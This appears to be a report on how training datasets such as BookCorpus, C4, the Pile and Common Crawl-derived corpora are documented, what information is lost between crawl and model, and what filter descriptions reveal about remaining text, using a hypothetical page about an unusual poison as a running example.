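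By then the original team had stopped distributing the files and was telling visitors to collect their own copy from Smashwords. Bandy and Vincent got the files through a security hole in the team's website, which they reported. They counted the words and sentences to check that they had the right data, and both totals matched the published ones exactly. The website also had a second copy with a separate file for each book, which was more than 170 million words shorter. Empty files probably explain part of the gap, but Bandy and Vincent could not account for all of it.

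For comparison, they collected details such as genre and price for 411,826 books that Smashwords displayed in April 2021. They did not collect the text, because buying the books that weren't free would have cost more than a million dollars. The table shows where some of their answers came from.

| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the team collect the books? | To match film dialogue with books | The team's paper |
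| Who funded the work? | Google, Samsung, two Canadian research bodies and the US Office of Naval Research | The team's paper |
| How many different books are there? | 7,185 | Comparing the files |
| Is anything missing? | 98 files are empty, and 655 fall short of the 20,000-word minimum | Measuring the files |
| Does it contain offensive material? | Yes. 984,028 sentences, about 1.3% of the total, include a word from a public list of obscene words | Searching the text |
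| Did the team clean the text? | Likely yes | Traces in the text |
| How many people wrote the books? | About 3,490 | Estimate from the 2021 Smashwords listings |
| Who downloaded the books, and when? | Unknown | None |
| Did the team keep the raw files? | Unknown | None |

The most surprising result was that BookCorpus contained 7,185 different books. Of these, 2,930 appeared more than once and six appeared five times, mostly because a book could be in several genre folders. Training on the whole set may have used the duplicated books several times as often as the rest, although nobody had chosen to give them more weight.

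Many files also contained statements that forbade the team's use of them. A sentence prohibiting redistribution "to others for commercial or non-commercial purposes" occurs 111 times, and one asking readers who had not bought the book to return to Smashwords and buy it occurs 788 times. Bandy and Vincent concluded that distributing BookCorpus had violated the restrictions on many of the books, but left it to copyright experts to determine the exact nature of the violations.

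The evidence on genre is weaker. Romance made up 26.1% of BookCorpus but 16.0% of the books on Smashwords in 2021. The BookCorpus figure includes duplicates, and Smashwords may have changed its categories since the corpus was collected. For example, BookCorpus had 600 books under "Vampires", a category with no books in the 2021 listings.

The datasheet itself contains a mistake in its estimate of the number of authors. Bandy and Vincent multiplied the number of books by the ratio of authors to free books on Smashwords, but their printed calculation uses 7,815 books instead of 7,185. With the correct number, their method gives about 3,210 authors. The error is harmless, and it is easy to find because they showed the calculation.

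Bandy and Vincent's datasheet for BookCorpus does not tell readers whether any of the books explain how to make a particular poison. They could count obscene sentences because a list of obscene words already existed. They answered "Likely no" to the questions about confidential material and export controls, and do not describe a search for either. The question about the poison would have been easy to answer with the files. Bandy and Vincent found a copyright notice that occurs only 16 times in 74 million sentences, and searching for a chemical's name is no harder.

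BookCorpus no longer has an official public version. Others have rebuilt it from Smashwords, and one of these replacements, with 17,868 books, became part of the Pile as BookCorpus2. Bandy and Vincent could not confirm that the files they examined were exactly those used to train BERT and other models.

### C4

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, consists of English pages from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Google researchers made it to train the model T5. They released their filtering scripts instead of the text, and running the scripts cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) put the text online for download and published a study of it, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. They provided three versions so that people could see what the filters had removed.

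| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All pages identified as English | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| After every filter except the word blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Final C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

Dodge and colleagues recommend documenting any web-crawled corpus at three levels: metadata (facts about the pages, such as their addresses), included data (the text in the corpus) and excluded data (the text that the filters removed). Datasheets cover how a dataset's makers cleaned it, but not what the removed items had in common.

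The only useful metadata for each page was its address. Dodge and colleagues counted the tokens from each website and found that Google's patent search contributed the most. Another patent site was in the top ten, and Wikipedia, newspapers and scientific publishers also ranked high. The corpus included 58,394 pages from .mil addresses, which belong to the US military, and 2,873 from the British armed forces and Ministry of Defence.

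A web address does not show when or where its page was written, so Dodge and colleagues inferred both from indirect evidence. They looked up a million addresses in the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages, and estimated that 92% of the pages were written between 2011 and 2019. But the archive had records for only about 65% of C4's addresses, and it sometimes first visits a page long after publication. For location, they used the country where each of 175,000 pages was hosted. The United States hosted 51.3%. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Indian and Nigerian sites can rent space on American servers, so the gap in pages written may be smaller.

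The documentation of C4 showed that it contained more text from Google Patents than from any other site. C4's filters were supposed to leave natural English, but machines produced some of the patent text. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, and Google translates foreign patents into English by machine. Some older patents had also been scanned and converted to text by software that makes spelling errors and skips words.

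Dodge and colleagues also searched C4 for benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to measure a model's abilities. If a test's questions and answers are in the training data, the model may remember them. The search looked for exact matches, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. For XSum, which asks a model to summarise a news article in one sentence, 15.5% of the correct summaries were in the corpus. For QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, 53.6% of the sentences were there but only 1.8% of the questions. The sentences came from Wikipedia, which is among the 25 websites that supplied the most text to C4.

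Dodge and colleagues could check for specific content in their benchmark search because they already had the exact wording of every test item. A reader looking for information on a poison would not know what wording to search for.

The study of excluded data examined one filter, a list of "bad" words first used to keep obscene suggestions out of a search engine. C4's makers dropped every page that contained any word on the list. According to the table, this removed about 30 million documents and 42 billion tokens, or 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained, probably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word, whatever its topic.

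Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law, religion or baby care. The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a small sample that the researchers read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless.

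The blocklist also affected some groups of writers more than others. Dodge and colleagues used a program that estimates which variety of English a text is in, and found that the list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The exact figures are uncertain because the program was trained on tweets, using census data about where people sent them from, and web pages are a different kind of text. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web corpora at all.

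C4's other filters removed about 1.2 trillion tokens, roughly thirty times as many as the blocklist, but the study does not analyse them in the same way.

Very few of these findings came from existing records. C4's makers had recorded the snapshot, the filter rules and the page addresses, and Dodge and colleagues had to measure or estimate the rest. They could not say who had written the pages. They thought C4 probably contained personal information and copyrighted text, but left measuring the amounts to later work.

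Readers could learn more about hazardous content from this study than from the BookCorpus datasheet, but still not enough. The study gives only the number of military pages, which might be technical manuals or notices about band concerts. Because C4 contains patents, it probably describes how to manufacture many chemicals, but the study doesn't show which ones. Dodge and colleagues also put a searchable index of C4 online, which was more useful for this purpose than the paper. Until the end of 2021, when their commitment to host it ran out, a reader could search for the name of a poison and see which pages contained it.

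C4 stayed in use for years. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) calls it one of the most widely adopted open datasets for training on text, and the paper's experiments used a version that had not been filtered with the word blocklist. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* still describes C4 as skewed towards patents, Wikipedia articles and American news, citing Dodge and colleagues.

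### The Pile

EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models, released the Pile around the start of 2021. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) wrote that no earlier creators of datasets for training massive language models had seriously documented their data. They described each of the Pile's 22 components and promised a datasheet, which they published separately a year later.

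| Component | Contents | Size (GiB) | Passes | Share of text read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | Web pages from Common Crawl | 227.12 | 1 | 18.11% |
| PubMed Central | Biomedical papers | 90.27 | 2 | 14.40% |
| Books3 | Books | 100.96 | 1.5 | 12.07% |
| OpenWebText2 | Web pages linked from Reddit | 62.77 | 2 | 10.01% |
| ArXiv | Scientific papers | 56.21 | 2 | 8.96% |
| GitHub | Program code | 95.16 | 1 | 7.59% |
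| FreeLaw | US court opinions | 51.15 | 1.5 | 6.12% |
| Stack Exchange | Questions and answers | 32.20 | 2 | 5.13% |
| USPTO Backgrounds | Sections of US patents | 22.90 | 2 | 3.65% |
| PubMed Abstracts | Summaries of biomedical papers | 19.26 | 2 | 3.07% |
| Project Gutenberg | Books from before 1919 | 10.88 | 2.5 | 2.17% |
| OpenSubtitles | Film and television subtitles | 12.98 | 1.5 | 1.55% |
| Wikipedia | English articles | 6.38 | 3 | 1.53% |
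| DeepMind Mathematics | Mathematical problems | 7.75 | 2 | 1.24% |
| Ubuntu IRC | Chat about the Ubuntu operating system | 5.52 | 2 | 0.88% |
| BookCorpus2 | Self-published ebooks | 6.30 | 1.5 | 0.75% |
| EuroParl | European Parliament proceedings | 4.59 | 2 | 0.73% |
| Hacker News | Discussion of technology | 3.90 | 2 | 0.62% |
| YouTube Subtitles | Captions written by people | 3.73 | 2 | 0.60% |
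| PhilPapers | Philosophy papers | 2.38 | 2 | 0.38% |
| NIH ExPorter | Summaries of US health research grants | 1.89 | 2 | 0.30% |
| Enron Emails | Emails from a US criminal investigation | 0.88 | 2 | 0.14% |

Gao and colleagues repeated the text in the Pile that they considered better, as Olmo 3's developers did later, so a component's size on disk can differ from its share of the text a model trains on. Common Crawl pages make up 27.5% of the Pile on disk but 18.1% of the training text. Wikipedia's share rises from 0.8% to 1.5%.

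The Pile's documentation is much more detailed for some components than for others. For arXiv, Gao and colleagues took every paper up to July 2020, dropped those that would not convert to plain text, and reported that 1,264,405 remained. For Stack Exchange, they kept the top three answers to each question, provided these had at least three votes, and counted 15,622,475 documents. In the same appendix, the entries for Books3 and Project Gutenberg each consist only of "No additional details". Both came from other people, who had already done most of the processing.

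*Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) likewise gives separate answers for the components, with document counts. Although Biderman and Gao had helped build the Pile, some answers are "we do not know", and some dates are still "[date]" placeholders. The datasheet says the Pile "probably" contains offensive text, and that its size makes checking every text impractical.

Measuring the text filled in some of the missing information. Gao and colleagues used software to estimate that 97.4% of the Pile is English and that the Pile has less profanity than its Common Crawl component alone. The profanity program was crude and flagged the German word "die", which means "the". They also used software to sort the English text of each component into 16 topics, which showed that programming, physics, logic and law were largely missing from the Common Crawl pages. With only 16 topics,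 though, an obscure subject would never get its own.

Gao and colleagues also recorded decisions that nobody could have worked out from the text. They preferred to document troubling material instead of removing it, because the Pile was for general-purpose models. But they left out the records of the US Congress, where they found a large amount of extremely racist content, and a site of erotic stories. They also listed five components that they had used without complying with the source's terms of service or having the authors' consent. One was BookCorpus2, which has the same permission problem as the original BookCorpus.

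Readers could check some components of the Pile, but not others, for a particular hazardous topic. The PubMed Central component is a nearly complete copy of a public library, so a reader could search that library. If a 2015 paper there discusses an unusual poison, the paper is very probably in the Pile too. The same applies to arXiv and to Wikipedia, where Gao and colleagues give the date of the copy they used.

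For components of the Pile that are samples, a reader can only estimate the chance that a given document was included. Gao and colleagues divided Common Crawl's files from 2013 to 2020 into 3,679 parts, processed 22 chosen at random, and kept about 24% of the text in them. One saved copy of an English web page therefore had roughly a 1 in 700 chance of reaching the Pile. If Common Crawl had saved 500 such pages about the poison, the Pile would on average contain fewer than one of them, assuming the quality filter treated them like other pages. For code, they randomly kept 95 GiB out of 631 GiB from popular projects, so any given file had about a 15% chance. Readers can make these estimates only because Gao and colleagues reported how they sampled.

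*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) used the Pile alongside C4. Copyright became the Pile's main problem, especially over Books3, which came from a private file-sharing site. Several EleutherAI researchers, including Biderman, later worked on a successor. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes it as eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. In July 2026, EleutherAI still had a web page for the original Pile that presented it as a test of a model's general knowledge.

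### What made reconstruction possible

The text of all three datasets had survived, although for BookCorpus this was partly luck. If the BookCorpus team had secured its website, Bandy and Vincent would have had only the published statistics and replacement versions made by other people. C4 could be recovered because Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots and the filtering scripts were public.

OpenAI did not release the training data for GPT-3, its 2020 model. Dodge and colleagues report that the mix was 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% pages from a collection called WebText2, 8% from each of two collections of books, and 3% Wikipedia. But without the data, outsiders cannot check the book collections for duplicates or empty files, which is how Bandy and Vincent learned most of what they know about BookCorpus.

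The size of each corpus also affected how it could be documented. BookCorpus has about a billion words, so two people could compare every file and read the few pairs that did not match. For C4, software could count web addresses and exact phrases across the whole corpus, but any judgement about what a page meant rested on a sample or a rough automatic label. The Pile is also too large to read, but its makers had assembled it from parts that people already knew, which could be described one at a time.

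Late documentation tends to describe a dataset's content better than how it was made, whereas a datasheet that a crawl's makers write at the time usually does the reverse. Outsiders with the files can count almost anything, but may never learn who made a decision or why. Most of the blanks in the BookCorpus datasheet are about how the team collected and cleaned the books. Ideally the makers would record their decisions as they go and also keep the text available for others to measure.

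If the text stays available, people can keep adding to the documentation. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) applied sixteen analyses to ten corpora, including C4 and the Pile, and reported large amounts of duplicate and machine-generated text, personal information, toxic language and benchmark data that nobody had documented before. By then, C4 and the Pile had been public for at least two years, and both already had long documents describing them. The analyses cover general statistics, quality, social factors and benchmark data, so a reader with a question about a particular poison would still have to search for it separately.

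## What is lost between Common Crawl and a finished dataset?

C4, three quarters of the Olmo 3 mix and the web component of the Pile all come from Common Crawl. Developers discard information at each step of turning its archive into training text, such as when they extract the text from each page and delete duplicates. Some of that information stays in the archive, where other developers can recover it. Other losses are permanent, either because the crawler never fetched the material or because nobody recorded which page a piece of text came from.

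### The archive and its records

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, after leaving Google, because he worried that Google's store of web data would give it a "monopoly of innovation". For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer for the Mozilla Foundation in mid-2023. Common Crawl had one employee around the time OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020.

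Common Crawl publishes a new crawl every few weeks and labels it by year and week, as in CC-MAIN-2024-10. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a crawl of 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (server names such as en.wikipedia.org). About 0.7 billion of the page addresses were new to the archive.

Common Crawl's *Get Started* describes the three kinds of file in each crawl. WARC files hold the raw data that servers sent, WAT files hold metadata computed from it, and WET files hold plain text extracted from it. In the August 2026 crawl, the plain text takes up about 7% as much space as the raw data.

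Common Crawl also publishes an index with a row for each page. The row gives the page's address, the time of the visit, the languages, a digest (a short code computed from the content), and the raw copy's file, position and length. Anyone who knows a page's address and crawl can therefore retrieve what the server sent that day.

### What the crawler reaches

Common Crawl keeps a database of addresses, which held 25 billion in August 2023, and visits only a few billion of them in each crawl. It chooses them mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily a domain can be reached through links from other domains. A domain's score is the sum of 1/*d* over all other domains, where *d* is the number of links on the shortest route from that domain. A domain with direct links from 10 others and two-step routes from 100 more would score 10 + 50 = 60.

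The crawler gives each page its domain's score, then raises the page's score if the page is new or has not been visited for a while. The cutoff depends on the monthly quota. High-scoring domains are more likely to be in a crawl and have more of their pages in it. A village chess club's website, with few links from elsewhere, is much less likely to be included.

Baack also describes what the archive leaves out. Each crawl samples pages from a site, so even Wikipedia is incomplete. About half of the addresses in a monthly crawl have been in earlier ones. PDFs are rare, so the archive may have pages that quote a technical report posted only as a PDF but not the report itself. Facebook has long blocked the crawler, and a growing number of publishers now do too. In 2023, most of the text was in English, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and multilingual sites tend to send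 it their English version.

Ostendorff (2026), who works for Common Crawl, tested in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* whether centrality leads the crawler to text that developers want. He defined a page's quality as the score that a developer's filter would give it. In a simulation where the crawler could fetch a tenth of the pages, visiting hosts in order of centrality found 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as visiting them at random, depending on the classifier. A crawler given each host's quality in advance would have found 4 to 8 times as many. Ordering by centrality also roughly halved the number of top-level domains (endings such as .org or .de) in the crawl.

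In a crawl from early 2024, the share of a host's pages that Common Crawl fetched was almost unrelated to their quality (correlation −0.08 across 5.7 million hosts). Ostendorff estimates that each crawl he examined left tens of millions of high-quality pages unfetched, although the crawler had their addresses. The estimate assumes that a host's unfetched pages resemble its fetched ones.

Ostendorff proposes fetching about three pages from each host, scoring them, and then crawling the best hosts in depth. In simulations with small budgets, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as crawling every host equally. But this method would make losses harder to study. Dodge and colleagues could examine the pages that C4's blocklist removed, since Common Crawl still had them. If a classifier decided which pages to fetch, the rejected pages would not be archived.

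### Articles that the index does not list

In November 2025, *The Atlantic* published Alex Reisner's investigation of Common Crawl. According to a trade-press summary, PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, he found millions of articles from newspapers and magazines that charge for access. Many news sites send the full article to every visitor, then run code in the browser that hides it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run that code, so it saves the whole article.

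Several publishers had asked Common Crawl to remove their articles. Its lawyer told a Danish rights group in December 2024 that about half of the group's members' content was gone. Reisner found that nobody appeared to have modified the content files since 2016, and that many of the articles were still in them. He also found that the search tool on Common Crawl's website returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained articles from the site. The tool gave similar false results for more than 1,000 other domains.

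Common Crawl's executive director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). He denied lying to publishers and wrote that the crawler does not evade access restrictions. He explained that editing the archive's files after publication would break their integrity. When a publisher objects, Common Crawl leaves the publisher's pages out of later crawls and makes the old ones inaccessible through its public tools and indices.

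The two sides disagree about whether Common Crawl misled anyone, but both accounts imply that the index can be missing pages that are still in the files. A developer who used the index to check whether a 2019 crawl contained a particular newspaper could wrongly conclude that it didn't. Checking the raw files would be more reliable, but those from the August 2026 crawl alone total almost 85 tebibytes compressed.

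Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that a trade body for American digital publishers sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter, which also asked it to remove content belonging to the trade body's members from existing datasets.

### One page from the crawl to a model

Suppose a retired chemist has a page on a university website that quotes the old report on an unusual poison. The page has a title, section headings, a photograph, a link to a PDF of the report, and a footer with a licence statement. It goes into FineWeb, an English dataset that Hugging Face made from Common Crawl's raw files and released in 2024. A classifier then selects it for FineWeb-Edu, a subset of educational pages that Hugging Face used as part of the training data for a small model called SmolLM2.

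| Step | What happens to the page | What remains on record | Can a later developer restore what is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | The crawler saves the page's code, but not the photograph or the PDF | Address, date, crawl and position in the archive | Only if the website still exists |
| Text extraction | Software drops the menus, the footer and the symbols that mark headings | The extraction code | Yes, from the raw copy |
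| Language identification | A classifier scores the page as English, so it stays | The score | Yes. Rejected pages are still in Common Crawl |
| Filtering | The page passes the rules on text quality | The rules, but not a list of the pages that failed | Yes, by running the rules again |
| Deduplication | Software keeps this page and deletes near-copies from the same crawl | Nothing about the deleted copies | Yes, by comparing the pages of the whole crawl again |
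| Mixing | Developers combine the page with text from other datasets | The fields that they chose to copy | Only by matching the text against the earlier dataset |
| Tokenising | A tokenizer turns the text into numbers, and the training software cuts them into windows | Often just the numbers | The text, yes. The address, only if someone kept a list |

Up to the deduplication step, a developer with enough computing power and the exact code can recover almost everything the crawler saved, but doing so takes a lot of work. Ostendorff wanted to compare good pages with bad ones, but developers typically publish datasets without the low-quality pages or the full range of scores. So he had to extract and classify the text again, which he did for about 0.25% of one crawl's files.

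Deduplication makes addresses less useful for searching. If 40 websites have nearly the same page about the poison, FineWeb's software keeps one and removes the other 39 along with their addresses. Someone who looked up one of those 39 addresses would wrongly conclude that the text was not in the dataset. The software also deduplicates each crawl separately, so a page that Common Crawl visited five times could be in FineWeb five times.

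Language identification can hide text without deleting it. Early versions of OSCAR, a multilingual dataset built from Common Crawl, sorted text by language line by line, which broke up any page with more than one language. In *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022) changed the software to keep pages whole and give most of them a single language label. The Alemannic German part then shrank from 7 megabytes to 360 kilobytes. Much of the text was still in OSCAR, but in pages labelled as German, where Abadji and colleagues found about 30 megabytes of lines that their software identified as Alemannic. An English-only dataset would lose such text altogether. For example, it would drop a German article that quoted the poison report in English, including the quotation.

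Developers most easily lose a page's origin for good when they mix sources. RedPajama, an open corpus from 2023, got its web text from Common Crawl through CCNet, a set of programs that rates pages with small language models trained on Wikipedia. The company Cerebras then removed duplicates and low-quality text from RedPajama to make SlimPajama. Each SlimPajama document has a label for its RedPajama component, such as "RedPajamaCommonCrawl", but no address, date or crawl identifier. To find out where a page came from, a reader would have to search for its text in RedPajama.

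### Extraction settings that no card records

A web page's code mixes the article with menus, advertisements and layout instructions. Extraction software determines what counts as text and how to represent features such as headings and lists. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) traces these choices for several well-known corpora.

| Dataset | How the developers extracted web text | Reason |
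|---|---|---|
| C4 | Used Common Crawl's plain text and kept only lines that end in a full stop or similar mark | To improve quality |
| The Pile | Used a program called jusText | Its output looked best on inspection |
| FineWeb | Used a program called trafilatura, which by default keeps list markers but not heading symbols | Nobody chose the setting, because the code accepts the default |
| DCLM | Used resiliparse, which keeps about 10% more text than trafilatura, including some section titles | It was eight times faster, with equal benchmark results |
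| Nemotron-CC | Used jusText | It gave 28.6% more high-quality tokens |
| Llama 3 | Removed all Markdown symbols (a common notation for headings and lists), but kept the structure of pages with mathematics or code | Markdown made the model worse |

Freeburg reports that no dataset card for C4, the Pile, FineWeb, DCLM, Nemotron-CC or several other corpora states how much structural markup, such as heading and list symbols, the text contains. Markup is easy to measure. Freeburg divided 13 public corpora into windows of equal length and counted the share with no such symbols. That share was 88.9% in C4 and 15.3% in a part of Olmo 3's corpus that a vision model had converted from PDFs. The count excludes documents shorter than one window, so the C4 figure describes only its longest pages.

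Freeburg also tested how much the symbols matter, using five models with 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters. Deleting a heading made the text after it harder for the models to predict, but changing the heading's notation made no measurable difference. This suggests that C4's rule, which deletes the whole heading, does more damage than FineWeb's default, which keeps the words. Freeburg is an independent researcher, and one of the paper's predictions, that conversion software would add structure to plain prose, was wrong.

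Extraction can also affect whether a reader finds a hazardous page. The chemist might name the poison only in the title and then call it "the compound". C4's rule would delete the title because it doesn't end in a full stop. The description would still be in the corpus, but a search for the poison's name would miss the page.

Freeburg could work out FineWeb's setting because Hugging Face published its code. The code does not specify an output format, so the result depends on trafilatura's default, which could change in a later version. A complete record therefore needs the version of each program as well as the code that calls it.

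### What "Common Crawl" refers to

Saying that a developer trained a model on "Common Crawl" does not identify a definite set of documents. Common Crawl has published regular crawls since 2013, each with one to four billion pages, and no two include exactly the same pages. A page that appears in two crawls may have changed between visits. The cutoff for very long pages also rose from 1 mebibyte (about a million characters) to 5 mebibytes in March 2025, according to an erratum alongside Skrenta's reply.

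Naming the crawl, or even the dataset, narrows down which text was used but may not fully identify it. Dodge and colleagues released three versions of C4 from a single crawl, and the largest has about nine times as many tokens as the smallest.

To identify the documents, a developer would have to give the following details:

- the identifiers of the crawls, and the list of files if the developer used only some of them
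- the extraction program, with its version and settings
- the language classifier and the score that a page needed
- the code for filtering and deduplication, in the order in which it ran
- any later sampling, with the random seed (the number that makes a random choice repeatable)

A list of the documents would be simpler and harder to get wrong. Few developers give all of these details, and some of the largest no longer name their sources.

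### Lost licences

Licence information also disappears. Website owners often put a copyright notice in the footer, which extraction software tries to remove. Abadji and colleagues delete runs of short lines from the top and bottom of each page, and their example of this rule shows a copyright line being deleted. Common Crawl's index has no column for licences, so a later developer would have to look for the notice in the raw copy.

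Information is also lost when people combine finished datasets. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets, most of them for fine-tuning, back to their original sources. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues report that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had licence error rates above 50%. Rondina and colleagues also found licences missing from many of the Hugging Face pages they checked.

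A wrong licence is arguably worse than a missing one, because the next person to build a collection may copy it without checking. The Initiative could correct the licences because each dataset had identifiable creators and usually a paper or website. Nobody could do this by hand for a few billion web pages, whose owners may never have stated a licence.

### Losses that developers could avoid

Developers cannot recover pages that the crawler never fetched, and the archive rarely shows who wrote a page or when. Most other losses are avoidable.

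FineWeb documents each page's origin well. Every document comes with its Common Crawl identifier, the name of the crawl, the URL, the crawl date and the path to the raw file, along with a language score and a token count. FineWeb-Edu keeps most of these fields and adds the classifier's score. A reader who finds the chemist's page in FineWeb-Edu can therefore go back to the original and recover the title, headings and footer.

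These records take little storage. Common Crawl identifies each page with a 128-bit (16-byte) number, so the identifiers for the 3.15 billion web documents in the Olmo 3 mix would come to about 50 gigabytes. The text, at roughly four bytes per token, is about 18 terabytes, or 360 times as much. Addresses and dates would add more, but a developer who has the identifiers can look those up.

Developers can also label pages instead of deleting them. OSCAR marks documents as very short, noisy or probably adult, and users decide which to remove. Developers who delete pages could publish the identifiers of those pages and the reasons for rejecting them. Common Crawl has released labels that show which pages one strict quality filter kept, and Ostendorff's analysis of 5.7 million hosts used these labels.

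Developers leave records out partly because of cost, but also because a list of addresses would help a publisher prove that a company had used its articles. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, *The New York Times* cites at least 16 million records from its websites in Common Crawl. Baack suggested that Common Crawl could change its terms of use to require anyone who trains a model on its data to give attribution, or even to explain how they filtered the data. Skrenta told Reisner that he did not plan to do this, because policing how people use the archive was not Common Crawl's job.

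Identifiers are useful only as long as Common Crawl keeps the old files. Publishers object that nobody can delete anything from those files, but that permanence also lets a developer recover a page from a ten-year-old crawl. If Common Crawl did remove the publishers' articles, their identifiers could no longer be used to retrieve them. Every derived dataset that had already copied the articles would still contain them, but there would be no original to compare them with.

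## What does a filter description say about the text that remains?

Much of what Common Crawl archives never reaches a model, because developers filter it first. A filter is a program that keeps or removes pages, paragraphs or sentences. Developers usually describe a filter by its rules, its cutoffs and the share of text it removed. A reader worried about hazardous text needs to know about the residual content, the unwanted material that remains after filtering, which is hard to infer from such a description.

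### How ordinary filters work

The simplest filters check pages against a list. An address blocklist removes every page from websites that somebody has identified as pornographic or otherwise unwanted, and a word blocklist removes every page that contains certain words. *WanJuan-CC* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes an English web corpus from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory whose makers used both, with about 13 million domain names and 36,289 words. They tried to leave out words that would delete too many pages, as C4's blocklist did. The retired chemist's page about an unusual poison would probably pass both checks, since it is on a university website and written in sober language.

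Rule-based heuristics check the form of a text. Developers wrote them to remove menus, lists of keywords and pages that the extraction software had garbled. Many of the rules come from C4 and from Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 language model. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to other languages, lists the Gopher cutoffs. Among other things, a document must have between 50 and 100,000 words, at most one symbol for every ten words, and at least two "stop words" (very common words such as "the" and "of"). *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes an Arabic pipeline that uses the C4, Gopher and FineWeb rules, and *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German one with similar rules.

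These rules don't test for a document's subject, but they can remove pages on some subjects by accident. C4's filter dropped every page with a curly bracket, because they usually mean program code. The rule would also remove a chemistry page whose author typed the formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language that uses curly brackets.

A perplexity filter compares each page with a reference text. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the *n* tokens of a page the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *pₙ*, the page's perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*). If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. The small models in CCNet were trained on Wikipedia, so a page with low perplexity reads like Wikipedia.

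*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-trillion-token English corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. CCNet, which grades text by perplexity, rated 21.9% of the corpus's web text as high quality, 28.5% as medium and 49.6% as low. To the developers' surprise, applying heuristic rules did not change these proportions, which suggests that the two methods measure different features of the text. The developers kept the heuristics and did not filter by perplexity.

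Learned classifiers are trained on examples of wanted and unwanted text. For GPT-3, OpenAI's examples of good text were Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. To make FineWeb-Edu, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) had a Llama 3 model score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate 410,000 of the scores, and kept the FineWeb pages that the classifier rated 3 or higher. Jin and colleagues focused more on surface problems and trained classifiers to recognise advertisements and text that did not read fluently.

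Soldaini and colleagues trained their toxicity classifiers on online comments that people had labelled as insults, threats, obscenity or hatred of a group. Their software then removed individual flagged sentences, so the rest of a page could stay in the corpus. A calm description of how to make a poison contains no abuse, so it should get a low score.

Deduplication removes copies regardless of subject. Some methods catch only exact copies or repeated addresses, but FineWeb's method, MinHash, also catches near-copies. It breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 short codes from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight codes match in at least one group. Pages that share a fraction *s* of their sequences therefore have a 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴ chance of matching. That chance is about 5% for pages that share half their sequences, 77% for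 three quarters, and over 99.9% for nine tenths.

### What three pipelines report

The table gives the published figures for FineWeb, the Common Crawl part of Dolma, and WanJuan-CC. The rows do not follow the order in which the steps were applied, which differs between the three.

| Step | FineWeb | Dolma (web pages) | WanJuan-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Kept pages with an English score of at least 0.65 | Kept pages with an English score of at least 0.5, which removed 61.7% of bytes | Text extraction and selection of English kept 52.6% of documents |
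| Heuristic rules | Gopher rules, with the language filter and address blocklist, left 36 trillion tokens. Later rules cut 20 trillion to 15 trillion | Gopher rules flagged 15.23% of characters, and a C4 punctuation rule flagged 22.73% | Removed 37.8% of documents |
| Deduplication | Cut 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion | Removed 53.2% of documents for repeated addresses, 14.9% of the rest as exact copies, and many repeated paragraphs | Removed 90.2% of documents |
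| Adult or toxic content | Address blocklist, with no separate share | Removed 5.5–7.3% of content | Removed 14.3% of documents |
| Learned quality classifier | Only for FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens | None | Removed about half |
| Result | 15 trillion tokens | 2.28 trillion tokens | 1 trillion tokens, from 1.48% of the original documents |

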